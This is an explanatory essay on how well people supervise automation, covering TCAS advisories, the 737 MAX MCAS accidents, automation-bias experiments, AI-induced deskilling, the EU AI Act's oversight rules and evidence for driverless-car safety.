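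The 2003 rule made the pilot's job simple to describe, but pilots often do it badly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) identified 1,176 initial advisories lasting at least eight seconds in a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. They scored the crews' responses in two ways. The first, stricter method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory required. The second allowed five seconds for the pilot to react and more time for the aircraft to change direction.

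| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Allowing reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite | 33% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

FlightGlobal reported the results of the strict method when they first came out, including the figure that a third of crews went the wrong way. Under the second, more lenient method, most of those crews appear to have responded slowly rather than flown the wrong way. A pilot who has to level off from a fast climb may still be climbing eight seconds later. The lenient method still counts 45% of responses as incorrect. For advisories to climb or descend, the share of correct responses never rose much above a third under either method.

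The study didn't investigate why. One possible reason is a lack of practice. According to EUROCONTROL's guide, there is one resolution advisory per 7,250 flight hours in this airspace, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years. Another possible reason is that many advisories seem unnecessary. About 64% of initial advisories are instructions to "level off", often given to crews who are climbing or descending quickly but already plan to stop 1,000 feet from the other aircraft. Pilots can't reliably tell these cases from real emergencies at the time, so the rule requires them to respond anyway.

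The benefit of TCAS depends on crews following its advisories. EUROCONTROL's simulations suggest that the TCAS logic cuts the risk of a midair collision to 4.9% of what it would be without the system. In the radar data, the vertical gap at the closest point averaged 393 feet when crews followed an advisory to descend and 250 feet when they didn't respond. Those averages cover only five and nine close encounters respectively, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect.

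### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus concluded that its aircraft could fly the manoeuvres more reliably than crews. On aircraft with its automatic TCAS function, if the autopilot is already on, it starts carrying out the advisory within five seconds. The pilot is then on the loop, watching and able to take over. If the autopilot is off, the display shows the pilot how to fly the manoeuvre. The function is on every A350 and A380 and on newer A320s and A330s. By September 2021, it was in use on about 31% of the A320 family and 33% of A330s.

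SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from a European air traffic research programme, proposed extending automatic responses to all aircraft with TCAS because pilots often don't respond as the system expects. The case for this is good because the crew is already supposed to follow the advisory without judging it, and automation removes the delay while a surprised pilot reacts. But the design figures don't show how many collisions it would prevent, and a pilot still has to notice if the autopilot does something wrong.

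Better logic can also help when people don't comply. ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS, chooses its advice from a table that engineers calculated in advance from a statistical model of air traffic. EUROCONTROL found that it gave about 47% more safety benefit than TCAS when one of the two pilots ignored the advice. In European simulations, it also gave about 60% fewer resolution advisories. Europe approved it for use in March 2025.

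Engineers plan for a drone's own system to start the avoidance manoeuvre if the remote pilot doesn't respond to a collision alert, for example because the radio link has failed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX, an automated system acted on a false sensor reading, and the crews had to work out what was wrong. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at steep nose-up angles. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which operated only in manual flight with the flaps up. If a sensor on the nose measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

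The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS software used only one on any flight. MCAS could push the nose down for nearly ten seconds at a time. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control column, but MCAS would push again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor reading was still too high.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people.

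Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognize the unwanted movement as a familiar fault, a runaway tail motor, and respond within about four seconds, but it had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement without the sensor failure that could cause it. In the real flights, the bad reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to find the cause amid several alarms that indicated other problems. A US House of Representatives committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and that Boeing had classed the result as catastrophic.

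The Ethiopian crew identified the problem and cut power to the tail motor, as Boeing's procedure required. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew needed time and a method that still worked, as well as a correct diagnosis.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, flew the same aircraft with the same bad sensor. They dealt with the fault by cutting power to the tail motor and continued to Jakarta. A crew could therefore do what Boeing had assumed, but it was unsafe to rely on every crew doing so.

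The original MCAS reversed the order in the NASA table. It acted on very little monitoring and left people to assess afterwards whether the action was right. The reactor trips in the previous section compared four channels and required two to agree. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement, though not which sensor is wrong. The updated MCAS compares both and doesn't act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up. It also pushes only once for each high reading, and never so hard that pilots can't overcome it with the control column. The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

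### Faults that pilots correct on ordinary flights

The 737 MAX accidents are evidence against relying on pilots to correct a machine quickly, but accidents are a biased sample because investigators rarely study flights on which a crew dealt with a fault and landed normally. Airlines have some data on ordinary flights from trained observers who sit in the cockpit and record problems and how the crew handles them. Drawing on such observations, a working group of US regulators and industry reported in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013) that pilots handle an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights.

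*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), by NASA's Jon Holbrook and colleagues, compares that figure with the accident record. From 2007 to 2016, the world's airline jets made about 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. If pilots handled a malfunction on 20% of those flights, they did so about 49 million times. If human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, a commonly quoted share, it played a part in about 310. On these assumptions, pilots successfully handled about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error.

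That ratio is a good reason not to judge pilots only by their accidents, but it doesn't mean pilots prevented 49 million crashes. Many malfunctions are minor, such as a failed backup component, and the aircraft would have landed safely if the crew had done nothing. Others need only a checklist that a computer could follow. The 20% also comes from a sample of observed flights, which may not represent airlines worldwide.

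The routine figures also don't support Boeing's four-second assumption, because pilots can be very good at handling ordinary faults and still be unreliable in emergencies like those the MAX crews faced. Most ordinary faults leave the crew time to talk, read a checklist and try something else if the first step fails. The MAX crews had an unfamiliar fault, several misleading alarms and an automated system that kept pushing the nose down.

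A designer deciding whether to remove the pilot would want to know how many of those malfunctions would have ended badly without one. Cockpit observers can't measure that, because every flight they watched had pilots aboard to respond.

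## Experiments on people who supervise automation, from the 1990s

Starting in the early 1990s, psychologists built simple flight simulations, programmed the automation to make mistakes at chosen moments, and counted how many mistakes people caught. Observers on ordinary flights can't test pilots this way because they can't make a machine fail on purpose.

### Watching a machine that usually works

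In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work through four 30-minute sessions on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, managed fuel in a set of tanks, and supervised an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges. When the system missed a fault, the participant had to spot it and press a key.

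For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of the faults, either about 88% or about 56%. For the others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the groups differed widely in how well they caught the faults that the automation missed. People whose automation had constant reliability caught roughly a third of these faults, while people whose automation varied caught roughly four fifths.

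The gap in how many misses people caught was large enough to outweigh the difference between the machines. If a machine catches 88% of faults and a person catches a third of the rest, about 8% of all faults get through. The alternating machine caught only 72% on average, but if a person catches four fifths of its misses, about 6% get through. Designers therefore can't work out how safe a person and machine will be together by assuming that the person's attention stays the same, though this isn't a reason to make machines worse.

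When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. Participants could therefore see the faults, but stopped checking often enough when they had other tasks. Psychologists call this complacency, though it is sensible to look mostly at the joystick task if the automation seems to be handling the gauges well. The experiment probably overestimated how well people catch failures in practice, because its automation failed several times in every session, while an operator of real equipment may wait years for a failure.

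### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine even though other information contradicts it. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights containing 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marker on a map. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

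| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct, of the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the overall score. Students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 events it handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If every event matters equally, a designer should install it. But a hazard that the aid's designers didn't foresee is more likely both to make the aid fail and to be dangerous, and students without the aid did far better on the events where it failed.

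On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was 94%. Nearly a quarter of them still followed all six of its wrong instructions. The aid didn't improve their joystick tracking, so there is no sign that they used the saved attention elsewhere.

Skitka's research group later tested whether working in pairs or training people about automation bias would reduce these errors. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which makes sense because a person can check a wrong instruction but has nothing to check when the system fails to give an alert.

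Trained professionals make these errors as well. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with an AI aid. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than 2 scans in 100, to automation bias. The aid still produced a net gain of about 9 percentage points, even though the clinicians were poor at catching its errors.

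### Four stages of a task

Skitka's aid both detected events and recommended responses, so her results don't show which kind of help did more harm. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a way to separate the two by dividing a task into four stages, each with its own degree of automation.

1. Information acquisition. A hospital monitor picks out a patient's abnormal readings.
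2. Information analysis. Software combines the readings into a diagnosis.
3. Decision and action selection. Software recommends or chooses a treatment.
4. Action implementation. A pump delivers the drug.

A doctor may choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis, or make the diagnosis and let software choose the treatment. The model's first two stages correspond roughly to monitoring and assessing. The last two split mitigation into choosing an action and carrying it out, which clears up much of the confusion about machines "acting last". Some systems from earlier sections look like this under the model.

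| System | Acquire | Analyse | Choose | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst steam generator tube, current practice | Instruments | Operators | Operators, using written procedures | Operators |
| TCAS, flown by hand | Machine | Machine | Machine | Pilot |
| Auto GCAS | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Designers using the model first judge each option by its effect on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

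Some practitioners found such scales of little use. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, recount that several airlines wrote policies around a fixed scale of automation levels and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer on and off in many combinations that don't fit a single ranking. Rating each stage separately helps, but more detailed ratings make it harder to draw a general rule.

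### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Wickens, published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it covered later stages of the task or did more within a stage. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. A correlation of 1 means the outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

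| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve performance in routine work and worsen it when people suddenly had to take over, which requires situation awareness, or knowing what state the system is in and what it is about to do. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The correlations measure how consistently an outcome moved in one direction, not how far it moved, so a designer can't use them to estimate how much performance would drop with a given increase in automation.

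The change was sharpest between the second and third stages, where the machine goes from explaining the situation to choosing what to do. Across six experiments that compared systems on either side of that line, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers think people who still choose the actions are better prepared to take over because they have to keep track of the situation.

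That explanation is plausible, but the −0.90 is the least certain number in the analysis because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown.

If the finding holds, designers have a reason, independent of technical difficulty, to make choosing and acting the last steps they automate. It applies only where a person would have time to take over, so it isn't an argument against Auto GCAS or automatic reactor trips.

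### Nuclear crews who didn't fit the pattern

Most of the participants in those 18 experiments were students doing tasks they had just learned. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four experiments used anyone else. One of the four measured air traffic controllers' performance after a breakdown and found no significant effect of automation.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then analysed an experiment of their own as a test of the lumberjack effect. Licensed nuclear operators worked in a full simulator of their control room. A computer helped them follow written procedures, in four arrangements ranging from fully manual to highly automated. In each scenario, a valve in the pressure relief system stayed open when it should have closed, much as at Three Mile Island. The crews' situation awareness rose with more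 automation, but their workload and their handling of the fault didn't change measurably.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. They had five main objections.

- The valve failed, but the computerized procedures kept working. A good aid should help a crew deal with a broken valve.
- The awareness measure asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
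- The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.
- Only eight crews took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so there was nothing to compare the failures with.

Mica Endsley, whose work on situation awareness is widely used in the field, agreed with most of this in 2024. She added that crews who had dealt with one stuck valve would be expecting another. But she rejected the objection about the valve, because a fault elsewhere often causes problems for automation. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) use three aviation events to argue, similarly, that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly. They also respond to the complaint about their awareness measure, saying that no such measure has been properly validated for process control.

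The 737 MAX accidents, which began with a faulty sensor reading, support Endsley on that point. But in those accidents the automation then did the wrong thing, while the crews in the simulator had an aid that kept giving good help. The simulator results are therefore decent evidence that automated procedures don't stop experienced crews from dealing with a plant fault, but little evidence about whether the same crews would notice if the procedures themselves were wrong.

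*Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) also used a more realistic setting than most, a rail signalling simulation. Workload fell as the level of automation rose, during both normal running and disruption, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. Again, though, participants supervised trains with a working automatic system, which is a different task from catching that system's mistakes. Experiments have mostly used either realistic work or failing automation, but not both, which is why neither side has been able to settle the argument.

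### Giving tasks back

If people lose track of a task when a machine always does it, one remedy is to give the task back to them now and then. Adaptive automation moves tasks between the person and the machine during operation. A system in a nuclear control room might carry out procedure steps while alarms are arriving quickly, and return them to the operators when the alarms slow down. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, a US Navy report from the early 1990s by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes adaptive automation as a way to keep automation's benefits while reducing drawbacks such as complacency.

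Designers have to decide what triggers a change in the division of work. The trigger can be an event, such as an alarm, or a drop in the operator's performance. Some researchers use signs of the operator's mental state, such as brain activity or heart rate. *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) includes the methods for classifying those states in its history of the field. Operators can also make the change themselves, which avoids surprises but adds a task when they may be busiest.

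In 1996, Parasuraman and two colleagues used the gauge task from the complacency experiments to test a simple way of sharing work between people and automation. Partway through, some participants took back the monitoring for ten minutes before the automation resumed. They later caught more of the automation's failures than participants who had supervised it the whole time.

O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the later research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Adaptive Automation* (2020). They found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and people's understanding of what the automation was doing. It also seemed to help people recognize and recover from automation failures, though they say the research on this is limited. The systems worked better when they behaved like good human crew members, for example in how they interrupted people.

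This evidence supports shifting tasks better than the count of 111 favourable sources in the NRC's later review, because it comes from measured performance. There is still a gap between the evidence and the main purpose. A system that takes over whenever the workload is high lets people practise only in quiet periods. They may stay alert and keep their ordinary skills, yet have no recent experience of the hard cases in which they would have to take over.

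### Losing a skill

Bainbridge had warned that operators' skills would fade without practice. "Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy", published in 2025 by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, provided some of the first direct evidence of this from AI in daily work. The study covered four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the video.

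After the centres introduced the AI, doctors used it for some colonoscopies and not for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 procedures each. The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

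| Period | AI in use? | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5). If patients were equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, doctors working without AI found none in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age, sex and other factors.

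The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain that, unless the AI was of little use to them. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed, or the mix of patients may have changed in ways that the adjustment missed. The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the AI. Three months is also a short time for very experienced doctors to lose a skill, though it may be long enough for them to get used to waiting for the machine to mark a spot. If that happened, the problem is one of attention and might disappear faster than a lost skill would.

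Studies of AI that writes text and code have found related effects. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) reviews several. In one field experiment, students with unrestricted AI did better at mathematics while they had it but worse on a later test without it. A tutoring version with safeguards, designed with information from teachers, mostly prevented the drop in later test performance. In another experiment, programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar software library understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at finding faults in code.

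Trifonov and Levit distinguish losing an ability from never gaining it. The Polish doctors could already find adenomas, while the students and programmers were still learning. For safety work, never gaining the ability may be the more serious problem in the long run. An experienced inspector who gets rusty can practise again, but an organization whose recruits have always worked with AI may have nobody left who can judge the AI's output independently.

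### What Article 14 asks of overseers

European law will soon depend on people doing what these experiments tested. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, decide on credit or form part of a medical device. The people who oversee such a system must be able to

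- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

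These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The experiments suggest that people find it much easier to stop or override a system they know has gone wrong than to notice that it has. Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes and had perfectly accurate gauges in front of them, but still missed about 40% of the events that it failed to report. Knowing about automation bias isn't enough either, since training helped when the aid gave wrong instructions but not when it failed to report an event. According to BrainFacts, reminding people that they were responsible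 for a hiring decision didn't reduce their reliance on an AI tool, but showing them several separate ratings instead of one overall score did help.

The two-person rule is more likely to work than the results for pairs suggest. Skitka's pairs worked as crews, while the Act requires each person to check the match separately. Two people who each miss 40% of errors would together miss 16% if their mistakes were independent. They will miss more if they tend to accept the same wrong matches, which is likely when both see the same two similar faces.

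People in the 1993 experiment caught nearly all the failures when they had nothing else to do, and when failures were frequent. An employer could give overseers fewer other duties. Frequent failures are harder to arrange with a good system, but airport security software does something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. This keeps the screeners looking and records how many fakes they find. Article 14 doesn't require anything like this, so a company can train its overseers and give them a stop button without ever learning what share of the system's errors they catch.

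## Driving, and how much evidence justifies removing the human, 2009 to 2026

Airlines and nuclear plants train the people who supervise their automation, but carmakers have given similar work to ordinary drivers. A few companies now run cars with no driver. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Crash records make it possible to estimate how much evidence a company needs before it removes the driver.

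### Four divisions of the work

| Arrangement | Monitors | Assesses | Mitigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with automatic emergency braking | Driver, with the car also watching the road ahead | Driver, with the car checking for imminent collisions | Driver, with the car braking if the driver is late |
| Driver supervising automated steering | Car and driver | Car in routine traffic, driver when it errs | Car in routine traffic, driver in emergencies |
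| Paid safety driver in a test car | Car and safety driver | Car, with the safety driver checking it | Car, with the safety driver as backup |
| Driverless car with remote staff | Car | Car, with remote staff advising on unusual scenes | Car |

With automated steering, the car carries out most routine actions while the driver still has to watch for hazards, which doesn't fit the idea that machines act last. When companies remove the driver, people's main remaining task during the trip is helping to assess unusual scenes.

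### Automatic braking across model years

Automatic emergency braking monitors the road ahead with sensors such as radar and cameras. An onboard computer processes their data and triggers the brakes when the risk passes a set level, according to the American motoring organisation AAA (2024). Like the fighter aircraft's ground avoidance system, it acts late to limit false alarms.

CarPro's *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems Much Improved* (2024) reports that in AAA's track tests, 2024 models avoided every forward collision at speeds up to 35 mph, while 2017 and 2018 models avoided 51%.

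The improvement on real roads is smaller. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, linked data on 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. According to Automotive Dive, cars with automatic braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes overall. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* reports a reduction of 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. Real crashes happen in rain, on bends and at speeds well above 35 mph, which probably explains much of the difference between track and road results.

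The same study found only a 9% reduction in single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles. All these figures measure how much the braking system helps a human driver, so they don't show how it would perform if no human were watching the road.

### Drivers who supervise the steering

Cars that steer themselves under supervision depend more on the driver's attention. In May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Federal investigators found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and that during those 37 minutes the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. Hands on the wheel are also poor evidence that a driver is watching the road. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers are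 paying attention.

Laboratory experiments had already found that people miss more failures when the automation usually works and they have something else to do. A paid safety driver may still miss failures despite having training and a duty to watch.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving system, with a paid operator at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

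| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the system starts a plan to slow gradually |
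| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer, at 39 mph |

The car detected the woman in time, but its software predicted her path wrongly. Whenever the software changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as standing still or travelling along the next lane. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely saw people crossing outside crosswalks.

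Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the system could check the hazard, or the operator could take over, but the car didn't alert her that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not just to make the impact less severe.

The Volvo had its own automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and such results are probably optimistic, given the 9% figure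 from real roads. But when a British testing organisation recreated the crash on a track, the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she glanced down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. In a later test at the site, a police officer could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have covered in nearly ten seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

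Uber at first put two people in each car. In autumn 2017, it gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars. It argued that a new tablet made recording events easier. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rules on phone use, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

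The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. In engineering terms, Uber's decisions mattered at least as much. The company had removed a second operator and an independent braking system, and delayed its own system's braking, so it relied on the remaining operator's attention to compensate for all three changes.

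When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and monitored their attention in real time. It also kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on, ended the one-second delay and let the car brake even when braking could only soften an impact.

### The miles needed without a death

A company that wants to remove the safety driver has to show that the car is safe without one. Test miles with a safety driver aboard are imperfect evidence because the driver prevents some crashes. Engineers can simulate what the car would have done without each intervention, but the result depends on how accurate the simulation is.

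*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles such a demonstration would require. The simplest case assumes no failures. If the failure rate is *R* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *R*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly *e*^(−*Rn*) when *R* is very small.

Suppose the company wants confidence *C* that its true rate is below *R*. It must drive far enough that a fleet with rate *R* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of getting through without a failure. Setting *e*^(−*Rn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

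*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*.

To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, a company must drive them without a death for a number of miles equal to about 3 divided by the human rate, since −ln(0.05) is about 3. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the company would need about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover them.

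A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the company then has to rule out luck as the reason there was only one. Showing a modest improvement takes much longer.

| Type of event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no failures | Miles needed to show a 20% lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
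| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column uses 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched drivers of that year would have been much worse than drivers in 2013.

Given these numbers, a company seems to have to put driverless cars on the road before it can prove they are safe. Starting with a small fleet reduces the danger. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 27.5 million miles without a death, so regulators would probably discover the problem long before the fleet reached 275 million. They would also see injuries and near misses much earlier than deaths.

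### Using less severe crashes

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company needs far fewer miles of driving to measure their rate. Using that rate to estimate the risk of death assumes that the ratio of injuries to deaths is roughly the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. A driverless car might avoid most minor crashes but occasionally fail to recognize a person lying in the road. An estimate based on its injury rate would then understate the risk of death.

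The formula also assumes that every mile carries a similar risk and that the car stays the same. A software update can remove one fault and introduce another. A new city brings different weather, road layouts and local habits. Earlier miles still provide some evidence if engineers can show that the change is small, for instance by rerunning recorded traffic in simulation, but the formula can't determine how much to discount those miles. Simulation is best at testing hazards that engineers already know about.

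Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026 and 271 million by June, an increase of nearly 4 million a week. At that pace, a completely new system could cover 3.9 million miles in about a week but would need about 16 months to cover 275 million. Companies update their software much more often than that, so evidence about deaths always comes partly from older versions.

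### Waymo's safety record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in five areas. The latest comparison runs to June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

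The company gets its own crash data from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It builds the human benchmark from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven, then adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The counts include crashes that another driver caused.

The comparison implies about 3 serious crashes for Waymo where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap, because Waymo's rate would still be roughly 85% below the benchmark with about nine crashes, the top of the 95% confidence range for a count of three. If the comparison is wrong, a bad benchmark is a more plausible reason than chance.

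Some of the benchmark's uncertainties can be checked. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The adjustment for location matters more in some places, because the benchmark for San Francisco is over three times that for Phoenix. Waymo also doesn't count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report, so its count of three may rise.

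The share of injury crashes that are serious also varies. About 1 in 60 of Waymo's injury crashes was serious, compared with about 1 in 18 in the human benchmark, so in this case counting only injury crashes would have underestimated the benefit. The benefit also depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, probably because it can do little about drivers who hit its cars from behind.

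There is less evidence from newer cities. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its comparisons because its cars had driven too few miles there. The newest figures include Atlanta and show no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. By the formula, Waymo would need to drive nearly 14 million miles there without a serious crash to rule out the human rate. The evidence on injury crashes in Atlanta is much stronger, with about 7 crashes compared with about 56 expected from the human benchmark.

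Critics also question whether the average driver is the right comparison. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars without automatic braking. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that being safer on average isn't enough, because a fleet could save lives overall while driving negligently or putting one group at greater risk.

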